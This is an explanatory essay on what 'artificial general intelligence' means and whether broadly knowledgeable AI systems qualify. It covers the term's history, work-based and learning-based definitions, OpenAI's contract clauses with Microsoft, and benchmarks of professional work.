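# Do AI systems with broad knowledge already amount to artificial general intelligence? Definitions, evidence and the problem of dating its arrival

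## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and where did the term come from?

Most people who use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would accept that it means an AI system with human-level ability across a wide range of mental tasks. But they disagree enough about what "human-level" and "wide" require that two people can look at the same test results for a system and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is AGI.

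In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Brockman also promoted Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* (2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, called Astra meaningful progress in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Both sides accepted the score, but it could not confirm or refute Brockman's claim because he had given no definition of AGI and no threshold for reaching it, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

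### From an ambition to a name

The ambition to build a machine with general intelligence is much older than the term. The researchers who gathered at Dartmouth College in 1956, at the start of AI as a field, hoped to describe intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. A year later, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, identified a difference between them, and chose an operation to reduce that difference. The method was general because it did not depend on the subject matter. But a person first had to translate each problem into the program's symbols, and the program solved little beyond logic proofs and small puzzles.

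Early predictions about AI far exceeded what programs could do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, expected machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) discusses this forecast alongside the claims of today's companies. Over the following decades, researchers made far more progress on single tasks such as chess, medical diagnosis and driving than on anything resembling human intelligence as a whole, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. Researchers call a system that is competent in only one kind of task narrow AI. The best-known example is Deep Blue, an IBM computer that could only play chess and that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

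The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared that same year in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for diplomacy. He had prepared the work for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, and he needed a term for the sort of AI that would upset the military balance. He defined it as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, that can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general ...", and that is usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence, from running a mine to planning a battle. General knowledge was in the definition from the start, but it was only one of three conditions, and Gubrud emphasized whether the machine could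 replace human brains at work.

Gubrud's usage didn't spread. The people who made the term common arrived at it separately, as Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011). Around 2002, Goertzel, an AI researcher, and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asked a circle that included the entrepreneur Peter Voss for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other suggestions less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

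One of the names Goertzel passed over was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for nearly the same idea. He thought its natural opposite, "weak AI", was a needlessly disparaging label for a program as good at chess as Deep Blue. "General" also recalled the g factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test likely to do well on others. He still had doubts about the word, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others and none will be totally general.

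The contrast with narrow AI implied a criticism of other researchers' work. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term was an attempt to get back to the field's original goal after years of chess programs and the like. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that separated researchers doing meaningful work from those getting nowhere. She points out that many of the supposedly limited projects later helped advance machine intelligence. Later developments tend to support her view, because the systems that people now put forward as AGI learned most of what they can do by training on one task, predicting text.

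The meaning of AGI also changed in a way that made it easier to achieve. The machine Minsky described could do physical work such as greasing a car. Robots turned out to be bad at folding laundry and turning doorknobs, and Mitchell says that common definitions then dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and later what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

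### Breadth, level and consciousness

Arguments about AGI often conflate three properties that can vary separately. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, level is how well it does them, and consciousness is whether it has any experience at all.

Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, uses two examples to separate breadth from level. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else, so its level is very high but it has almost no breadth. The first large language models (neural networks trained to predict text) had breadth but a low level, because they would attempt poems, summaries, translations and code but did most of them badly. Nobody thinks the calculator is AGI, but whether the early language models were depends on the level the definition requires. They qualify if there is no minimum level, but not if AGI requires expert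 performance in every field, a standard no human has ever met.

Superintelligence, an AI system far above the best humans in nearly every mental task, is at the far end of the level scale. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a passage the blogger jefftk (2026) quotes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Goertzel and the other early users of "AGI" expected machines to pass through the human level on the way to superintelligence, and Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". In ordinary usage, people have since come to blur AGI with superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's article that many people who say AGI either mean superintelligence or are wondering whether the machine has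 a soul. Someone who takes AGI to mean superintelligence will not consider a broad but error-prone system close to AGI, whatever the evidence of its breadth.

Consciousness came into the discussion partly because "strong AI" had two meanings. The philosopher John Searle used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, which he set out to refute. Kurzweil later used it for a level of ability. This ambiguity was Goertzel's other reason for avoiding the term. A system could in principle do everything a human professional does and have no experiences, or have experiences and be incompetent, so a definition based on ability can leave open whether a system has experiences. Gubrud said outright that his general systems need not be "conscious" or have any competence beyond what their job required. The claim that certain abilities are impossible without consciousness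 is a separate one and would need its own evidence.

### Why predicting text produces breadth

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which engineers call weights. Text goes in as a sequence of tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. What comes out is a probability for every token that might follow. In the first and longest stage of training, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the network and scores its prediction at each position. The usual score, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

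loss = −ln p(actual next token)

Suppose the text says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. The loss for the word "Canberra" is about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 if the model gave it 90%. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the process repeats over the whole collection.

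The model learns the fact about Australia from its training text, without anyone entering it by hand. Grammar is enough to predict that the name of a place comes next, but after that the loss falls only if the weights somehow encode which place. Predicting the next line of a proof, the dose in a medical textbook or the verdict in a court report also takes more than grammar. As Musser says, next-word prediction demands considerable knowledge of the world as well. Developers train on text from nearly every field because that is what is available, so the model ends up with facts from nearly every field. Its breadth comes from this material, and nobody planned it at the outset as a way to build general intelligence.

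Early training collections were small and rather odd. OpenAI trained GPT-1, the first of its series, on about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure, then refined it on material that included questions and answers from Quora, according to a Steven Levy profile excerpted in Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023). OpenAI said it had used more than 100,000 graphics processors for Astra, in its largest training run so far, Fried reported.

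A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than following instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Alignment here means training the model to act as its users and makers intend. The stages build on one another. Brockman, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, said that a better pretrained model learns faster from trial and error because it needs to make fewer mistakes. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and software, which is probably one reason why a model's level varies so much between fields even though it covers many of them.

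Weights that predict a medical textbook well contain a good deal of medicine in some form, but how far the model can apply it to a new patient has to be tested, because the training method doesn't settle it. Developers also normally leave the weights fixed once training ends, so the model has to receive anything it needs from yesterday's conversation again as input.

### Benchmarks and harnesses

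Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OSWorld 2.0, for example, measures how well a model operates a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while the model before it scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

It is hard to infer general ability from a benchmark score. When a person passes the bar exam, others can reasonably infer many abilities the exam didn't test, because human abilities tend to occur together. Mitchell argues in Scientific American that this inference fails for machines, because the questions, or close variants of them, may have appeared in a model's training text. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model could do what a person with the same score could do. Broad training data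 makes this problem worse, since the more text a model is trained on, the harder it is to find a question that is new to it.

The other complication is the harness, the software around a model that passes it inputs, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, and Business Standard notes that the model was the same in both. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote down, and its best score was 62.7%. The other harness kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories, and the best score rose to 99.9%.

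It is therefore unclear what "this" refers to in the question "is this AGI?" ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Business Standard compares the retained reasoning to a person remembering what they have just tried, which would make the fuller harness the fairer test. Both positions seem defensible, provided that anyone quoting a score also names the harness.

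### Three families of definition

Most current definitions belong to one of three families, according to what they count.

Some definitions of AGI are based on the work a system does. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires breadth (most economically valuable work), a level of performance above that of humans, and autonomy, meaning that nobody has to direct each step.

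Some definitions of AGI are based on a system's ability to learn, so they consider how it acquired its skills. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark therefore uses games that require only very basic knowledge, so that broad knowledge gives a system little advantage.

Definitions by profile compare a system with the human mind ability by ability. According to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, thinks of AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A system with a single serious gap would not meet this definition.

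The three families of definitions treat broad knowledge differently. Under the first, it counts to the extent that it helps a system get jobs done. Under the second, it is closer to a nuisance, because it can be mistaken for an ability to learn. Under the third, it is one ability on a list, so a model that has absorbed most of what people have written but retains nothing from one day to the next still lacks another ability on that list.

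## Is a system AGI if it can do most paid work?

The best-known definition of AGI based on work comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For several years, a lot of money depended on this definition. Anyone checking whether a system meets it must first settle several things that OpenAI did not specify.

### What the charter's wording leaves open

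OpenAI did not say how much human help a "highly autonomous" system may have. A system might work for a week without instructions and still need someone to check the result, or it might need approval for every payment. Most human employees have managers and reviewers too, so the phrase presumably allows some supervision.

The charter's plural "systems" is also ambiguous, because it could cover a collection of specialised programs, such as one for accounts and another for legal contracts. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, which became public as an exhibit in the Musk v. Altman trial, uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). A large enough collection of narrow programs could arguably meet the charter's definition but not the contract's.

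"Outperform humans" could mean doing better than the average person in an occupation, the best person in it, or an untrained adult. It could also refer to quality, speed or cost. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That version is easier to meet because matching humans is enough and physical work is excluded. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a definition that doesn't mention work, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

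"Economically valuable work" might or might not include nursing, cooking and construction, which are paid but physical, or raising children, which is valuable but usually unpaid. The answer also depends on which year's work we count. When a machine takes over a task, the price of that task tends to fall and people move to other work, so the work that still pays well tends to be whatever the machine can't do. If we always compare a system with the current labour market, it could take over more and more of today's work without ever reaching "most". Fixing a reference year would avoid this, but the charter doesn't specify one.

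"Most" needs a unit too. Suppose an economy has ten occupations and a system beats the workers in six of them. Each of those six accounts for 5% of all wages, and each of the other four accounts for 17.5%. Let s be 1 for an occupation in which the system wins and 0 otherwise, and let w be the weight we give that occupation:

share of work = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

Suppose a system can do six of ten occupations, and each of those six accounts for 5% of wages. The system is AGI if all ten occupations are weighted equally, because its share is 60%, but not if they are weighted by wages, because its share is then only 30%. The result can also depend on whether we count occupations or tasks. A system that could do 80% of the tasks in each of the ten occupations, but not all of the tasks in any, would easily qualify if we counted tasks but would score zero if we counted occupations.

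### Nilsson's employment test and high-level machine intelligence

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, had proposed something similar in 2005, in an *AI Magazine* article called *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an employment test that would require AI programs to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. This is an easier standard than outperforming people, and it gives a scale instead of a single moment of arrival. Nilsson also argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, which would rule out a bundle of separate programs.

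Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence, which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys ask respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. This definition settles some questions the charter leaves open, because "every" removes the need to weight tasks and the comparison explicitly includes cost.

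The wording of the question has a large effect on forecasts. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Respondents may think a job involves more than its tasks, or they may not have thought much about either question. Either way, 2047 is not a forecast for AGI under the charter's definition.

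### The definition in a contract

OpenAI attached practical consequences to AGI. In its charter, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The consequence involving the most money was in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in the company since 2019.

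When its partnership with Microsoft began, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects this and later versions of the wording. OpenAI later said that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when it had attained AGI, according to VentureBeat. Such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". So six people applying a vague definition could cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, from OpenAI's most valuable technology. Fortune wrote that Microsoft was reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

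In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete threshold in 2023. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Information based this on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and the companies had not disclosed the agreement itself. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described the profit condition as an addition to the requirement of outperforming humans at most valuable work. It also noted that OpenAI was making a loss and expected no annual profit before 2029.

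Profit is easier to measure than general ability but is a poor proxy for it. A narrow system that designed one very successful family of drugs might earn $100 billion, while a very general system that its owner gave away would earn nothing. The words "ability to generate" also weaken the test's main advantage, ease of measurement. An accountant can verify past profits, but any claim that a system could generate $100 billion is a forecast, and the two companies would have had opposite interests in it.

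In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. These terms removed much of the incentive for a premature declaration, but the panel would still need a definition to apply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that it was unclear which definition the panel would use or how the panel would work.

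The arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, but they did not describe either. On 27 April they amended the agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

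Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. He was clearly right about the revenue share and probably right about the rest, though the announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or the research rights that had depended on the panel. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that in the same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new company principles that put less weight on a future AGI than the charter had. When Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, the payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether he was right.

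Two parties with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried a board, a profit figure and a panel before settling on a date. This suggests that a definition based on work is hard to make precise, but I don't think it proves that it can't be done. Companies simplify contracts for many reasons, and both sides got other things they wanted from the amendment.

### Tests built from real work

Researchers can measure how well AI systems do paid work without a contractual definition of AGI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), developed at OpenAI, is probably the closest test to the charter's definition. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. Workers in these 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The 44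 are only about 5% of the 831 occupations in the paper's wage data, but they account for a much larger share of wages, so the choice between counting occupations and counting wages matters here too.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation compared the model's product with the human one without being told which was which. On the 220 public tasks, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional 47.6% of the time. The judgements are noisy, since human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

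Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. All of the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. Missing knowledge of the field was not the most common problem, which bears directly on whether broad knowledge is enough. When the team told GPT-5 to check its files carefully and made some changes to its harness, its win rate rose by about 5 percentage points.

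Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, got a very different result at almost the same time. They collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, game development, product design and video. They gave the original briefs and files to AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept each agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six.

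Much of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% probably comes from the choice of work. The median Remote Labor Index project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, while Patwardhan and colleagues' experts estimated a median of 5 hours for their public tasks. The freelance projects also include far more design and audio-visual work, and far less writing and research. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval shows how much AI could help workers but can't measure whether AI could complete projects from start to finish.

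The automation rate counts every project equally, while a second measure, "dollars earned", adds up what the freelancers charged for the projects that an agent completed. The average project cost about $633 and the median only $200, so the ten-occupation problem also arises in real data. An agent that completed most of the cheap projects could have a high automation rate and still earn a small share of the money.

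Both results describe models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current systems can do. OpenAI's launch table for Astra includes neither test, but it includes two others that involve practical work. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 31.4% for the best competitor in the table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Agents' Last Exam, listed under computer use, Astra scored 59.3%, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5.

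More than doubling a score from one model to the next is rapid progress. But OpenAI reported these figures itself, and each is the best result at any effort setting. The table also has no human scores, so it doesn't show whether Astra outperforms professionals. On AutomationBench, it would if they scored 30% but not if they scored 95%.

### Why finished tasks don't add up to a job

GDPval's tasks are self-contained. The model gets the request, the relevant files and a description of what to produce, and it hands in its work once. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is. They also ran a version with prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, and it struggled in particular to work out the missing context.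 OpenAI says that Astra is better than earlier models at filling routine gaps and at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. That would help with this problem, but a company's description of its own product is weak evidence.

Both benchmarks also leave out parts of work that are hard to standardise. GDPval excludes tasks that need communication between people, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that nobody has written down). The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require interaction with the client, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. Yet dealing with clients and with the results of earlier decisions is a large part of many jobs.

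Adding more tasks improves coverage but doesn't solve this problem. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 new tasks from Snorkel AI, which cover 36 occupations missing from GDPval and bring the total to 80 occupations. The new tasks are harder in some ways, with a median of six reference files instead of one and an estimated four hours of expert work instead of 2.34. The 2.34-hour figure is less than half the median that OpenAI's experts gave for the public GDPval tasks, so estimates of task length are evidently rough. The new tasks are still separate assignments with the materials supplied.

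Errors also accumulate over a job. Suppose a system gets each step right 90% of the time, and a month's work consists of 20 steps that all have to be right. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance of a correct month is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. People doing real work improve their odds by noticing and fixing mistakes, so a system's success depends on whether it can notice its own. In GDPval, the models' win rates fell steadily as task completion time rose. Some researchers measure this directly as a time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate.

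If the system can't catch its own mistakes, a person has to, and the cost of that can be large. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. With w as the share of comparisons that the model wins, the expected time is:

model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

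An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time. If the expert reviews GPT-5's work and does the task over whenever it doesn't win, the expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the expert, but this process was only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do everything. With the older and weaker GPT-4o, it was slower.

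The estimate somewhat undervalues the models because it ignores the time people spend reviewing one another's work, but it also overvalues them by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. An employer who can tolerate many mediocre slide decks might not tolerate even one such mistake. Graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that included giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud.

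### Running a business, and whether economic effects measure ability

In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, endorsed a criterion that avoids the problem of judging AI by isolated tasks. In his view, an AI agent would count as AGI if it built and ran a business worth a billion dollars, even if the business soon disappeared. He conceded that even a large number of such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia.

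That concession seems to me to give up most of what the charter asks for.

A simple app can become very popular for a few weeks, partly by luck. If thousands of agents each launched one, a single success would be weak evidence of what the typical agent can do. Building a company like Nvidia takes decades of engineering, hiring and negotiation, and much economically valuable work is more like that than like launching a hit app.

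Huang's criterion also depends on what customers and investors do. The main objection to defining AGI by work is that economic effects depend on prices, law and adoption as well as ability. A system might diagnose patients better than doctors do and replace none of them, because the law requires a doctor's signature. It might do a job well but cost more to run than the worker's salary. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption and growth figures lagging indicators, because electricity, airplanes and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy. Economic effects can also overstate ability, since a company might replace its support staff with a bad system because it is cheap.

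Defenders of work-based definitions can reply that work is at least observable: a client either accepts a building plan or sends it back, even if people disagree about whether the machine that drew it understands buildings. Defenders can also define AGI by what a system could do if people let it, as the surveys of researchers do with questions about feasibility rather than adoption.

These two replies conflict. In the economy we can observe only adoption, which depends on law and price as well as ability. Isolating ability requires a test that holds law and price fixed, and such tests have so far left out much of what makes up a job. The Remote Labor Index is a reasonable compromise, because it judges work by whether a client would accept it, without the influence of the client's budget and habits.

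Tests like these are more informative when a system fails than when it passes. If a system has every file and instruction it needs and still can't complete most projects to a client's standard, it doesn't meet the charter's definition, and neither regulation nor slow adoption can explain the failure. A system that passed would still have to show that it can work out what needs doing, work with people and keep working for months with little supervision.

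## Is a system AGI if it can learn any new skill as well as a person?

A system might pass a test of paid work because it learns quickly, or because its developers trained it on very similar work. The difference shows when the system gets a job nobody prepared it for. Some researchers therefore define general intelligence by how well a system copes with tasks that are new to it, whatever those tasks are worth to an employer. The two best-known definitions both include equations but differ in how they treat what a system already knows.

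### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had proposed the name "artificial general intelligence", later tried to define intelligence mathematically. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard. An environment is anything that responds to those actions, such as a game of chess. After each action the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number that is higher when things are going well. The equation is:

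Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, and Σ_μ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only include environments where this total can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but not complex, because a very short program can print it.
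- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one of 2 bits with a weight of 1/4 and a complex one of 5 bits with a weight of 1/32. Agent A scores 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, so its universal intelligence is 0.25. Agent B scores 0.5 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one, for a total of 0.125 + 0.031, or about 0.16. B has the higher unweighted average, but A counts as more intelligent because the weighting favours success in simple environments.

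Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on it. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58.

Under this definition the chess computer Deep Blue has almost no intelligence, because it earns rewards in only one environment. Even a simple program that repeats the actions that have earned it rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter also considered a 1921 definition of intelligence as the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge possessed, and asked whether it would make a library intelligent. They concluded that an agent may need to know many things to do well, but must also be able to use that knowledge.

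### Objections to the equation

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities, which holds even though nobody can check for every regularity. If mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. A practical test could sample environments and use a measure of complexity that also accounts for running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into something researchers can compute.

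The length of the shortest program also depends on the reference machine, the abstract computer that runs it. Changing the machine alters complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, but a few bits can reverse a ranking. If another machine swapped the complexities in the example above, A's score would fall to about 0.03 and B's would rise to about 0.27. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem and say they have no elegant solution. They suggest allowing only very simple reference machines, and they expect the choice to matter little for agents that do well in a wide range of environments.

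Some critics reject the weighting entirely. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting matters because B would beat A if the weights were equal.

The equation also doesn't define a human level, which is a more serious problem for the question of AGI. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses. Their definition also doesn't depend on how an agent achieves its results. An agent gains from learning quickly, since it loses reward while it is still finding out what to do, but a machine that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would count as highly intelligent too. Someone who thinks that enough knowledge amounts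 to general intelligence could fairly comfortably accept this definition.

### Chollet's case against counting skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, took nearly the opposite view of stored answers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can get a system to any level of skill at a task they know in advance, either by building in the relevant knowledge by hand or by supplying unlimited training data. The system's performance then mostly reflects what the developers knew and the data they supplied, and is a poor guide to how it would handle a task they hadn't foreseen.

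Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. His full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. Each task contributes roughly this much:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches. Priors are the share of the solution's information the system had at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it received while practising, also as a share of the solution. Generalization difficulty is the share it couldn't take directly from its starting knowledge or its practice.

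As a rough illustration, suppose two systems, a novice and a veteran, reach the same skill at a new game, with skill and value both set to 1. The novice started with 10% of the solution, picked up 30% from practice and worked out the remaining 60% itself, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The veteran started with 80%, picked up 10% and worked out 10%, so it scores 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. Relevant knowledge lowers the veteran's score both by making the denominator larger and by leaving less to work out.

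This is the strongest challenge to treating breadth of knowledge as general intelligence. Developers train a large language model on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so when it answers a question in medicine or law, it probably started with much of the solution. A correct answer then shows a lot of skill but little intelligence in Chollet's sense. The formula barely penalises knowledge that is irrelevant to the task, so a model's expertise in tax law would hardly count against it in a puzzle about shapes. But knowledge of many fields is no evidence that a system could learn a new one.

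Chollet's formula uses the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can compute it exactly, and nobody knows what share of a given solution is already in a model's weights. It is also unclear what the "system" is when we apply the formula to a language model. Chollet distinguishes the intelligent system, such as a training procedure, from the skilled program it produces. A language model is the product of training, but it can also learn new rules from its input during use, so it fits both descriptions.

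*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A patient cares whether a surgeon is good, not whether she needed fewer practice operations than her colleagues. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and doesn't claim it is the only valid one. It seems more useful than a tally of existing skills for predicting how a system will do at unfamiliar work.

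He also rejects a universal scale of intelligence. People can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or find their way around in four dimensions, so human intelligence is specialised, although it covers far more than the problems it evolved for. Chollet would therefore compare machines with people on tasks that people can do. He considers general intelligence a matter of degree, but ARC Prize, the foundation he later started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, sets the threshold for AGI at the human level, requiring a system to learn as widely and as efficiently as people do.

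### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Nobody can calculate how much a person or a model already knows about a task, so Chollet proposed tasks for which acquired knowledge should be useless. They draw only on core knowledge, which some developmental psychologists believe people have from birth. It consists of the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals, along with the basics of number and geometry. The tasks therefore exclude language, arrows and familiar games like chess.

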